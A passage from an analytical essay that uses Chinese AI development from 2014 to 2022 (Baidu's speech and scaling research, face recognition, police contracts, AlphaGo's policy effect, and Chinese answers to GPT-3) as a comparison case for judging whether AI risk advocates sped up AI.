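All this is consistent with the critics' claim, which is about people who believed in AGI and would pay for one enormous general model. Baidu in 2015 even supports it in some ways. The company had money, GPUs, a team that could use them and a curve showing that errors kept falling with more data. Yet it trained its largest speech models on 16 GPUs, while the computer Microsoft built for OpenAI had ten thousand. Ng told Harris that computers that think like people were much further off than some believed,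 and that superintelligence was overhyped. He said almost all the economic value came from systems that learn to match an input to a known output, such as a recording to its transcript. That view gave him good reason to build a better speech recogniser, but little to spend a fortune on predicting text.

### People, papers and chips from abroad

Deep Speech belonged to Baidu, but an American laboratory made it. Ng, who grew up in Hong Kong and Singapore, had worked at Stanford and Google. Adam Coates, the laboratory's director, came with him from Stanford. Coates had led a team there that used ordinary Nvidia chips to roughly match Google Brain's network for $20,000, a fiftieth of the cost. Awni Hannun had been Ng's doctoral student, according to his biography for the *Stanford EE Computer Systems Colloquium*. Bryan Catanzaro had worked at Nvidia. The telephone conversations used to train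 Deep Speech came from American collections.

Deep Speech is therefore very weak evidence of what engineers in China would have done without the West. The Beijing laboratory is better evidence, since it had put deep learning into a product before Ng arrived. But Yu had earned his doctorate in Munich and worked for Siemens before NEC. Baidu also opened its first small Californian office, where all 30 or so senior staff were Chinese, because it wanted Silicon Valley's engineers.

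Yu's personal importance also complicates the defenders' case. He knew Hinton before Baidu made its offer, and he urged his friend Ng to join Baidu. If Yu had stayed at NEC, Baidu might have taken up deep learning a year or two later. Defenders can't easily say that individuals such as Yudkowsky made little difference and also treat Baidu's early start as inevitable.

AI risk advocates had no visible part in any of these careers, papers or chips before late 2014. Baidu and Google were not independent cases, however, because both drew on academic work on neural networks at Toronto and elsewhere. Even the imagined history without Yudkowsky and Bostrom includes AlexNet. Baidu is therefore a useful control for the advocates' influence on commercial interest in deep learning, but it can't show whether China would have developed the method alone.

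### Dario Amodei's year at Baidu

Dario Amodei, who later pushed for GPT-3 at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, worked at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory from November 2014 to October 2015. He had read Yudkowsky with interest, and in 2008 he became active on the forums of GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism. Metz and colleagues describe him as having ties to the effective altruism community. So at least one person from the advocates' circles worked for Baidu.

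Amodei can't have caused Baidu's investment, however, because he arrived more than two years after Yu opened the Beijing laboratory and six months after Baidu announced Ng's appointment and the $300 million. His role in the original Deep Speech was also small. Hannun and colleagues thank him, among several others, for "helpful conversations" and don't list him as an author. Coates told RE•WORK, an events company, that the project began in late 2014, but the team had 5,000 hours of recordings ready by December, so it had probably started before Amodei joined.

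*Deep Speech 2* lists its 34 authors alphabetically, so Dario Amodei's name coming first doesn't show that he led the work. The paper came out two months after he left Baidu. He was a full member of the team, but nothing published there separates his contribution from anyone else's.

Baidu may have had more influence on Amodei than he had on Baidu. He had a doctorate in biophysics and a few years of cancer research behind him when he joined a team that was finding that more data and larger networks kept reducing speech recognition errors. Five years later he wanted to use all ten thousand of OpenAI's new GPUs for one language model. This sequence doesn't prove that the speech results persuaded him, but if they did, the belief in scaling that critics trace to effective altruists came partly from a Chinese company's work on speech recognition.

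## 2014 to 2019: face recognition, state buyers and the shock of AlphaGo

In face recognition, a group in Hong Kong and an American company solved the same problem in the same months. Both tested their programs on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which University of Massachusetts researchers had built from photos on the internet. It contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people, according to *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (2014). A program must decide whether each of 6,000 pairs of photos shows the same person. People get 97.53 percent right.

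### DeepID and DeepFace

The Hong Kong group worked under Xiaoou Tang, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. *Deep Learning Face Representation from Predicting 10,000 Classes* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) presented the group's DeepID system. The team trained many small neural networks to identify which of 8,700 celebrities was in a photo, each using one patch of the face, such as the area around an eye. They then discarded the layer that produced the name and kept the 160 numbers in the layer beneath it. These numbers also described people who were not in the training photos, so the team could use a statistical formula to judge whether two photos showed the same person.

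*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described Facebook's face recognition system, which used one large network with more than 120 million parameters. Other software first located 67 points on the face in each photo and used a three-dimensional model to turn the face towards the camera. The researchers trained the network to identify more than 4,000 people, then used the output of the layer before the final naming layer to represent each face.

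| System | Training photos | Accuracy | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's record from 2013 | 99,773 | 96.33% | 220 |
| DeepFace | at least 4 million | 97.35% | 159 |
| DeepID | 202,599 | 97.45% | 153 |
| People | | 97.53% | 148 |

DeepID beat DeepFace by six pairs, well within DeepID's margin of error. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014), a later paper from Tang's group, puts that margin at 0.26 percentage points, or about 16 pairs. The two systems were equally good, although Facebook had used about twenty times as many photos.

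Both papers appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2014. The submission deadline was 1 November 2013, according to CVPR's *Area Chair Guidelines*. Facebook's paper was public by 13 March 2014, when Hasnain (2014) posted a link to it on a personal reading list. The Hong Kong team therefore had a deep learning system for faces months before it could have read about Facebook's. The team had also published two papers in 2013 that applied deep networks to faces, one of them with an accuracy of 92.52 percent on the same test. In the lag formula, C − A is about zero, and the Chinese date is independent.

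The accuracy figures are less certain evidence than the method. Sun and colleagues revised their paper after submitting it, since they cite reports from April 2014 and compare their result with the 97.25 percent that Facebook first announced. Their system scored 97.20 percent before they added a final step that adapted it to the test photos and raised its score to 97.45 percent. They may have added the step to overtake Facebook. Facebook also improved its figure before the conference.

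The two teams also drew on some of the same earlier work. Both cite AlexNet, and DeepID's formula for comparing faces came from researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, who held the 2013 record. Tang had earned his doctorate at MIT. The episode is a fair example of what Robert Merton called a multiple, a discovery that several researchers make independently at about the same time.

Neither team had a visible connection to AI risk advocates. Sun and colleagues thank Huawei, the Hong Kong research council, China's national science foundation and Guangdong province for funding. The teams' matching results are therefore not direct evidence of how much advocates sped up AI. They do show that researchers in Hong Kong could keep pace with a rich American company when everyone agreed on the goal and the work needed only a modest amount of computing, so lack of skill is a poor explanation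 for why Chinese laboratories later lagged behind OpenAI. Those laboratories may have lacked money, chips or interest, and a lack of interest would support the critics.

Tang's group, like Baidu's speech team a year later, found that more data reliably improved results. Raising the number of people in its training set from 136 to 4,349 (five doublings) increased accuracy by 10.13 percentage points, about two points per doubling. The group wrote that it looked forward to larger training sets. *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014) called data more important than algorithms and introduced a free collection of 500,000 photos from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

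There was soon little room for further gains. By December 2014 Tang's group had reached 99.47 percent, or 99.52 percent after correcting three pairs that the test's makers had labelled wrongly, which left about 29 mistakes. In February 2015 *DeepID3* tried much deeper networks and got the same 99.52 percent. A test of whether two photos match has a ceiling, and after reaching it a laboratory has little reason to train a network a hundred times larger. Predicting text has no such obvious ceiling, so a language model can keep improving long after a face recogniser is good enough to sell.

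Tang and several colleagues founded SenseTime in October 2014. Its customers came to include phone makers, banks and police forces. They wanted accurate recognition of faces and objects, which Tang's research had already shown was possible, and they had reason to buy it without being persuaded that AGI was near.

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

The most influential result from China in these years came from an American company, Microsoft, at the Beijing research laboratory it had opened in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia. In December 2015 four of the laboratory's researchers, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, published the residual network, or ResNet.

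They were trying to work out why very deep networks did worse than shallower ones, even on the examples used for training. A network with more layers should do at least as well, because the extra layers could pass their input along unchanged. But on one set of small images, a network with 56 layers made more training errors than one with 20, so the problem was in the training process itself.

The team added shortcuts that carry the input x around a few layers and add it to their output F(x), giving F(x) + x. The layers then need to learn only the change to x, and if no change is useful, training can push F(x) towards zero. On the much larger ImageNet collection, going from 18 to 34 layers without shortcuts raised the error from 27.9 to 28.5 percent. With shortcuts, the error fell from 27.9 to 25.0 percent. Microsoft won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a group of these networks, some of them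 152 layers deep. The correct label was missing from their top five predictions for only 3.57 percent of images.

A Swiss group had published highway networks, which have adjustable shortcuts, seven months before ResNet. But ResNet was simpler, and engineers adopted it almost everywhere. DeepMind used residual networks in a 2017 version of its Go program. Every transformer, including GPT-3, has the same kind of shortcut, which four people in Beijing made practical.

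ResNet is hard to classify as a Chinese or an American achievement. Microsoft paid the salaries, bought the GPUs and encouraged its staff to publish in English. The researchers had grown up and studied in China, and He had earned his doctorate in Hong Kong under Tang, who had worked at the Beijing laboratory. Soon afterwards He moved to Facebook in California, while Sun became chief scientist of Megvii, a Beijing company that competed with SenseTime.

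Whether ResNet counts as a Chinese or a Western result makes little difference to the dispute about AI risk advocates, because people outside the movement produced it. Microsoft did not invest in OpenAI until 2019, and nothing connects its Beijing laboratory's work on images with the movement. The question matters more for judging what China could have done without the United States. ResNet is hard to cite as proof of Chinese independence when no Chinese company had built a comparable laboratory in 1998, but counting it as American means accepting that American AI depended on researchers trained in China.

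### Police contracts and commercial software

Chinese face recognition companies also had a customer with enormous amounts of data, the state. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether working for the police helped these companies develop products for private customers. A police department that hires a company to analyse its video gives the company many images of the same faces from different angles. The company can use that video, or a program trained on it, to develop products for shops. But the contract also takes up engineers who could have worked on commercial products, so it could either help or slow that work.

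The economists identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies and searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 public security contracts involving at least one of the companies. For 919 of the companies, the first government contract came from a public security agency. The economists called a contract data-rich if the prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) had more surveillance cameras per person than the median. They counted the software products that each company registered with the government.

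Their model compares three things at once: the time before and after a contract, companies with and without one, and data-rich and data-poor contracts.

y_it = Σ β1_T · T_it · Data_i + Σ β2_T · T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of commercial products company i has released by half-year t. T_it is the number of half-years before or after the company's first contract, and Data_i is 1 if that contract was data-rich. The term α_t removes anything that affected all companies at the same time, γ_i removes anything permanent about one company, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β1_T measures what a data-rich contract added beyond a data-poor one.

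After three years it had added 1.9 commercial products, a 20.2 percent increase over its level before the contract. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Government software increased by 2.9 products, or 51.9 percent. The two groups of companies had released software at similar rates before their contracts, which supports a causal reading. The result also held when the economists excluded Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts from a company's home province, where political connections might matter most. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, a conference discussion of an earlier draft, Bombardini (2021) credited this work and a companion paper as the first to show such spillovers from government purchases of AI.

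The study has several weaknesses. The economists didn't observe data passing from the police to companies; they inferred it from the number of cameras. They counted products, which treats a minor tool and a major system alike. They sorted the software by type of customer using a neural network with a median accuracy of 72 percent, although they set it to be cautious about calling a product commercial. Companies with data-poor contracts also released many more commercial products after signing, about 5.8 over the same three years. The extra data therefore explains the smaller part of the growth, and the study doesn't show how large the industry would have been without state contracts.

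A second paper, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines why the police bought the software by combining the contracts with records of protests and other unrest drawn from news reports. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* gives the total as 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020. Where unrest rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), local purchases of face recognition for public security rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

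Unrest might be more common in cities that were about to buy the technology anyway, so the economists also used the weather. Storms and rain affect whether people gather but give a police department no other obvious reason to buy software. Using only unrest predicted from weather, on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, they found an effect of just under 0.40. The same weather led to about a quarter less unrest where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation above average. This second estimate is weaker, and is significant only at the 10 percent level in the simplest version of the model.

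The companies benefited too. Two years after a first contract from a police agency in an area with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, and it was three times as likely to begin exporting. The 48.6 percent can't be compared directly with the 20.2 percent in the earlier study, which measures only the additional benefit of a data-rich contract. Beraja and colleagues don't think Chinese AI rests mainly on repression, and they describe most of the new products as small inventions that don't advance the technological frontier.

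Fears about AGI played no part in the state's demand for face recognition. The first study records 1,899 government contracts for face recognition and 755,134 surveillance cameras purchased in 2014, two years before AlphaGo became famous. This supports the defenders' view that Chinese AI would have grown without the advocates. It also suggests why that growth favoured face recognition over language models, since a company with a police contract earned money by recognising more faces in more videos and had little reason to use its GPUs to predict text. State demand also had political consequences. In October 2019 the United States restricted American sales to SenseTime, Megvii and other companies, citing their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

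### AlphaGo and the national AI plan

Yudkowsky reportedly helped DeepMind find funding. If DeepMind changed what the Chinese government did, the AI risk movement may have influenced the control case by a route unrelated to language models.

AlphaGo was DeepMind's program for Go, a board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. It searched ahead using two neural networks, one that suggested promising moves and one that estimated who was winning. The first network learned from 30 million positions in human games, and the program then improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion in October 2015 and the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. That July, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation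 Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.

The New York Times reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government believed Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and later invested in Chinese AI companies, called AlphaGo's matches China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, comparing them to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. He said 280 million people in China had watched the games against Lee Sedol. As an investor, he had some reason to favour a dramatic story, but the professors also thought the defeat had affected politicians. South Korea's government announced a trillion won (about $860 million) for AI two days after Lee Sedol's match, which also suggests that the defeat influenced policy. Officials are unlikely to have planned a programme that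 size in two days, though, so the defeat probably led them to bring forward or enlarge work they had already begun.

Much the same seems to have happened in China, where AI had a place in policy before the match:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | Robin Li of Baidu proposes a state-backed "China Brain" project to a national political advisory body |
| July 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" policy names AI as one of eleven areas for development |
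| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 16 March 2016 | The legislature approves a Five-Year Plan, drafted before the match, that lists AI among technologies to develop |
| May 2016 | Four government agencies issue a three-year AI plan and aim for a market worth 100 billion yuan by 2018 |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on the future of AI and on research strategy |
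| March 2017 | The premier mentions AI in his annual report, and the science minister says that officials are drafting a national plan |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the national plan |

Officials were already drafting the plan in March, before the match against Ke Jie, so that match can't have started it. The match against Lee Sedol is a better candidate, but Internet Plus had put AI on the government's agenda eight months earlier. The three-year plan of May 2016 carried out part of Internet Plus, so officials probably thought of it before AlphaGo won.

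The 2017 plan was much more ambitious than the May 2016 plan, which came from lower-ranking bodies and covered only three years. The State Council itself issued the 2017 plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan. AlphaGo probably helped to raise both the ambition and the political rank of China's AI plans, but the White House reports appeared in the same interval, and Chinese officials had good reason to read them as evidence of a rival's intentions. We can't separate the two influences by their dates.

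The advocates' contribution to AlphaGo's effect is also uncertain. Thiel's money helped DeepMind in its early years, but Google had owned the company for about two years when AlphaGo beat Lee. Facebook had its own Go program, which played like a strong amateur when DeepMind announced its victory over the European champion. Without DeepMind, somebody would probably have beaten a top professional later, perhaps within a few years, and shocked Chinese politicians then. DeepMind made this happen earlier, and it may have survived because of an introduction that Yudkowsky made. DeepMind was therefore only partly responsible for China's AI plan, and the advocates were only partly responsible for DeepMind.

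Even if AlphaGo had a large effect on the plan, it may not have had a large effect on Chinese AI. On 11 July 2017, nine days before the plan became public, SenseTime announced that it had raised $410 million. In November the science ministry assigned four companies to lead national projects: Baidu on self-driving cars, Alibaba on managing cities, Tencent on medical images and iFlytek on speech. SenseTime later joined them, for computer vision. None of these projects aimed to build a general language model. If AlphaGo sped up anything relevant to the dispute over GPT-3, it did so by drawing attention, money and students to the field, and those effects are much harder to date.

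Tencent's reaction to AlphaGo was plainly to copy it. DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in January 2016, and Tencent began its own Go program, Fine Art, soon afterwards. Fine Art won a computer Go tournament in Tokyo in March 2017, about 14 months after DeepMind's publication. That interval fits copying, so it doesn't limit how long Tencent might have taken to build such a program without DeepMind.

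From March 2016, China was no longer a fully untreated case. If DeepMind made Chinese AI grow faster, a comparison that ignores this will understate the advocates' influence. The error is probably minor for face recognition, since the laboratories, companies and police contracts all came before that date. It could be larger for the investment boom that followed the plan.

### Alibaba's DAMO Academy

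In October 2017, three months after the plan, Alibaba announced a research organisation called the DAMO Academy (Discovery, Adventure, Momentum and Outlook). Alibaba said it would spend $15 billion on research over three years and open laboratories in China, the United States, Russia, Israel and Singapore. The laboratories would study machine learning, language processing, computer chips and quantum computing, among other subjects.

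Only part of Alibaba's pledge was for AI, so the sum isn't directly comparable with Baidu's $300 million laboratory in California. Alibaba had already spent about $2.5 billion on product development in its previous financial year, so $5 billion a year would have doubled that spending, assuming the pledge included existing work.

Alibaba had reasons to hire researchers whether or not a computer had beaten Ke Jie. It had set up an institute for data science and machine learning in 2014, and its cloud business competed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all ran large research groups. At most, AlphaGo affected the date and scale of the announcement. The timing does fit the view that AlphaGo and the plan had set off a rush. Companies in China gain from being seen to support national goals, and a pledge made so soon after the plan may have been partly meant to please the government. The academy's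 mixture of subjects shows that in 2017 Alibaba saw language processing as one useful technology among many. Its researchers did not train very large language models until after OpenAI had done so.

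## 2017 to 2022: scaling language models before and after GPT-3

In 2015, Baidu's speech team found that training on ten times as much speech cut errors by about 40 percent. Nine Baidu researchers then looked for similar patterns in other uses of deep learning. They reported their results in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) in December 2017, two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws for language models.

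### Baidu's power law

The team tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each training set and drew samples that roughly doubled in size, the largest hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each sample they searched for the network size that worked best, because a network that is too small stops improving as data is added. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters, for example, levelled off at about 170 hours of audio. They measured errors on examples that none of the networks had trained on. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, which the 10,000-GPU system Microsoft later built for OpenAI could have supplied in two days.

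In every task, the errors followed a power law over a wide range:

ε(m) ≈ α · m^β

Here m is the amount of training data and ε is the error. The constant α depends on the problem and the design of the network, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls as m grows. A better design lowered α but left β unchanged, so the ratio between two designs' errors stayed the same however much data both received.

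| Task | β | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Language modelling, by character | −0.094 | 19% |
| Language modelling, by word | −0.066 | 14% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. For the language models, the error is the loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the actual next word or character. When the data grew tenfold, the best number of parameters for a word model grew only about fivefold.

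Hestness and colleagues concluded that "simply scaling your training data set and models" would probably improve accuracy in a predictable way. A company could therefore estimate how much computing it would need to reach a target accuracy.

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and eight others published OpenAI's scaling laws. They tested the transformer, while Baidu had tested older designs that read text one step at a time. They also measured how the loss fell with parameters and training compute as well as data. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) describes the loss as following a power law over a very wide range if all three quantities grow together.

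OpenAI's version was more useful for planning a large model. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) credits Baidu with a "strikingly consistent" pattern but notes that the study gave no way to predict a particular model's performance. The basic finding was still the same. Kaplan and his co-authors cite Baidu's study, and later papers, such as *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023), cite the two together for the power law in data.

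The study was probably done in California. Greg Diamos, one of its nine authors, was at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory in June 2016, according to AIwire's *Baidu Researcher* (2016), and he and his co-author Sharan Narang had worked on Deep Speech 2 there. Like Deep Speech, the study is therefore weak evidence of what engineers in China would have found on their own.

### Why Baidu did not train a very large model

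Baidu doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it went no further, but the study suggests some reasons. Of the models tested, language models improved most slowly with more data. At the measured rate, halving a word-level language model's loss would take almost 40,000 times as much data, while ten times the data halved the errors in speech recognition. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need "significantly more data" to improve much. A manager choosing between the two based on these numbers would have put more money into speech recognition.

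In 2017 it was unclear what a better language model would be good for. Hestness and colleagues valued language models mainly as components that helped speech recognition and translation systems choose likely word sequences. OpenAI's first GPT model was six months away, and nobody had shown that a large enough model could write articles or answer questions without further training. The team was also short of computing power. The largest models often ran out of GPU memory, and the longest training run took six weeks. The team thought splitting models across several chips would help but require major software changes.

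Baidu also had other plans, and in January 2017 it hired Qi Lu, a former Microsoft executive, to rebuild the company around deep learning, augmented reality and image recognition. It had plenty of AI staff, with 1,300 in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Sunnyvale, according to The Edge Malaysia. But Andrew Ng, who had built up the team, left that March. In November, the science ministry gave Baidu the national project on self-driving cars.

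Several of the people who understood scaling best then worked for American companies. Narang and Yanqi Zhou, another of the nine, co-wrote the October 2019 paper on T5, Google's 11-billion-parameter language model. A third, Mostofa Patwary, worked at Nvidia on Megatron-LM, software that splits a language model across many GPUs. Jared Casper and Bryan Catanzaro, who had helped build Deep Speech, worked on it with him. Amodei had gone to Google and then OpenAI before the study appeared.

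Baidu's study weakens the claim that effective altruists discovered scaling, since a commercial laboratory with no visible interest in AI risk had already found that error falls predictably as data increases. But that finding was not enough to make Baidu bet on scaling. Even after GPT-3, the essay *Scaling hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, called scaling "so unpopular an idea" that few organisations were likely to change their research plans.

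### The Chinese answers to GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The model could attempt a new task from a short description or a few examples in the user's text. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days of compute. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 large models that Chinese laboratories released from 2020 to 2022. They read the papers and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories. Their sample includes image models as well as language models. These are the main answers to GPT-3:

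| Model | Main developers | Released | Parameters | Compute (petaFLOP/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,640 |
| CPM (part of Wu Dao) | Beijing Academy of AI, Tsinghua University | Dec 2020 | 2.6 billion | about 8 |
| PLUG | Alibaba | Apr 2021 | 27 billion | about 427 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab | Apr 2021 | 207 billion | about 796, uncertain |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | Oct 2021 | 10 trillion, in experts | about 64 |
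| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | Oct 2021 | 245 billion | 4,095, or 3,070 on GPT-3's basis |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | Dec 2021 | 260 billion | 3,634 or about 490 |

Some of the compute figures should be treated with caution because Ding and Xiao's table and text disagree. Their table lists 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations for ERNIE 3.0, a smaller Baidu model with 10 billion parameters that trained on 375 billion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2.3 × 10²², nearly ten thousand times as much.

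Wu Dao received the most attention. The Beijing Academy of AI, a non-profit sponsored by the science ministry and the city government, presented four models as Wu Dao 1.0 in March 2021. More than 100 scientists had worked on them, according to *Large Language Models for Chinese*. Wu Dao 2.0 followed in June with a claimed 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and English-language reports called it the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao consider Wu Dao 2.0 overhyped. It was a family of separate models for text, images and other tasks, and no paper clearly describes the one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

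### Why parameter counts mislead

Wu Dao 2.0's headline parameter count also depended on its mixture-of-experts design. A dense model such as GPT-3 uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only one or a few of them. If a layer has a hundred experts and each token goes to one, 99 percent of the layer's expert parameters are unused for that token. Developers can therefore multiply the parameter count by adding experts, with little extra computation per token. According to *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a single expert had up to 10 billion parameters in models whose total could exceed a trillion.

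Alibaba's M6 models show how far parameter count and training compute can diverge. The first version, built with Tsinghua University, had 100 billion parameters in March 2021. Later versions had 1 trillion in May and 10 trillion in October. The last had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but, by Ding and Xiao's estimate, used about one fifty-seventh of its training compute. That estimate may be too low, but Alibaba trained the model on 512 Nvidia V100 GPUs for ten days. Even at the chips' top speed, that would be 640 petaFLOP/s-days, less than a fifth of GPT-3's total. The developers also saved computation by first training a model whose layers shared one set of parameters, then giving each layer its own.

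Parameter counts can be misleading for dense models too. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, Yuan 1.0 on 0.7 and PanGu-α, by the usual account, on about 0.2. OpenAI's scaling laws had implied that most additional compute should go to a bigger network. In March 2022 DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that data should grow as fast as parameters, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Ding and Xiao report that the race to build ever larger models then slowed.

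### Two ways to measure the lag

China caught up with GPT-3 in parameter count after 11 months. On 26 April 2021, Huawei released PanGu-α, the first dense Chinese model larger than GPT-3. Ding and Xiao write that Yuan 1.0 also came within a year of GPT-3, but they date it to October 2021 in their table.

The lag is longer when measured by training compute. Ding and Xiao report that Huawei's team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, having used 796 petaFLOP/s-days, about a fifth of GPT-3's total. Alibaba also stopped early, training PLUG on 128 Nvidia A100 chips for 35 days instead of the planned 120. Even the full 120 days would have used only about 1,460 petaFLOP/s-days at the same rate.

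The figure for PanGu-α is uncertain. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) doesn't give a compute total. It lists 260,000 training steps with their batch sizes, and multiplying these gives about 409 billion tokens, ten times as many as Ding and Xiao report. If that count is right, PanGu-α used about 5,900 petaFLOP/s-days, and China matched GPT-3 in compute within 11 months as well.

The model's results suggest that the smaller total is more likely. On the same test text, its loss was only about 4 percent below that of a version with 13 billion parameters. By OpenAI's scaling law, a model 16 times larger should have had a loss nearly 20 percent lower if both had trained long enough. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI measured its law on English. But Zeng and colleagues also call the model "still under-trained", because its loss was still falling when they stopped.

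Yuan 1.0 is then the first candidate to match GPT-3 in compute. Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, released it on 10 October 2021, 16 months and 12 days after GPT-3. Wu and colleagues computed its 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days as follows:

8 × 180 billion tokens × 245.7 billion parameters ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹)

Yuan 1.0's total counts eight operations per token and parameter, rather than the six in GPT-3's, because Inspur's engineers saved memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. With six operations, Yuan 1.0 comes to about 3,070 petaflop/s-days, or 84 percent of GPT-3's total. The compute lag was therefore at least 16 months, assuming that the low figure for PanGu-α is correct.

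Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan came nearly 19 months after GPT-3, and its compute is even less certain. In their text, Ding and Xiao cite an estimate by Baidu's researchers of 28 days on 2,048 V100 chips, or about 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days. To reach that total, the chips would have had to run at half their top speed, slightly better than the 45 percent that Inspur achieved on its own cluster. The total is so close to GPT-3's that Baidu's researchers may have been estimating how long a run of GPT-3's size would take. Ding and Xiao's table, however, lists 4.2 × 10²² operations, or about 490 petaFLOP/s-days. If the table is right, Titan used less compute than PanGu-α.

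Neither lag shows when a Chinese model could do what GPT-3 did. Huawei's team tested how well the versions of PanGu-α with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters learned from examples in the prompt, but published no such scores for the largest version. Wu and colleagues report that Yuan 1.0 beat PanGu-α by a wide margin at answering questions, but the PanGu-α scores they list match those of the 13-billion-parameter version, so they compared Yuan 1.0 with a model about a nineteenth of its size.

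### Did any of the projects begin before GPT-3?

The papers suggest that these laboratories had not been working on very large models before May 2020, so their late finish dates matter more than they otherwise would. Zeng and colleagues write that GPT-3 and their own early experiments inspired PanGu-α's design, and they copied OpenAI's method for filtering out low-quality web pages. Their web text runs to December 2020, so they can't have finished assembling their training data until at least six months after GPT-3. Inspur's web text runs into 2021. Wu and colleagues present GPT-3 as the milestone they meant to build on, and compare their model's size, compute and loss with it.

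The Beijing Academy's first language model, CPM, came out six months after GPT-3. It had only 2.6 billion parameters and took two weeks to train on 64 GPUs, so its developers could have planned and built it entirely after reading OpenAI's paper. Ding and Xiao call it China's first large-scale pre-trained model. The press compared its successors to GPT-3, in headlines such as VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese language equivalent of GPT-3* and He's report on Wu Dao, *China's GPT-3?*. Headlines are weak evidence of the developers' motives, but these are consistent with the papers.

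Some of what the projects needed existed before GPT-3. Baidu had published language models under the name ERNIE since 2019, though these were far smaller than GPT-3. Huawei had introduced its Ascend 910 chip in 2019. The three state-backed laboratories in Ding and Xiao's study all opened within a year and a half of the national AI plan, Zhejiang Lab in September 2017, Peng Cheng Lab in March 2018 and the Beijing Academy in November 2018. So money, computers and organisations were ready when GPT-3 appeared, but the available evidence doesn't show that anyone in China had begun to build a dense model of that size.

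The Beijing Academy doesn't fit the critics' argument well. Ding and Xiao describe it as China's most ambitious project explicitly aimed at AGI, yet it didn't scale up language models until OpenAI had done so. Wanting to build AGI therefore wasn't enough to prompt scaling. The people at OpenAI also needed to believe language models were the way to get there, and to find funding.

GPT-3 gave Chinese laboratories a political motive to build large language models as well as a method. OpenAI didn't offer China access to its API, the paid service that let outside programs use the model. An expert at the Beijing Academy warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource, and compared their development to an arms race. Zeng and colleagues also cite GPT-3's limited access and mostly English training text as reasons for building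 a Chinese model. If critics are right that advocates made GPT-3 come sooner, these reactions are the clearest sign that the effect reached China.

American hardware also connects the projects. Only three of the 26 teams explicitly reported training without Nvidia GPUs, and most of the other 23 named the Nvidia chips they had used. PanGu-α is the main exception. It was trained on 2,048 Ascend chips that Huawei had designed, although the Taiwanese company TSMC had manufactured them. Huawei's team split the model across the chips with its own software. The team therefore did much of the engineering itself, while pursuing a goal that came from OpenAI.

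### Google, Microsoft and Naver

The Chinese dates alone can't show whether 11 or 16 months was slow. Companies elsewhere that read the same paper are a useful comparison:

| Model | Company | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Google | Oct 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | Feb 2020 | 17 billion |
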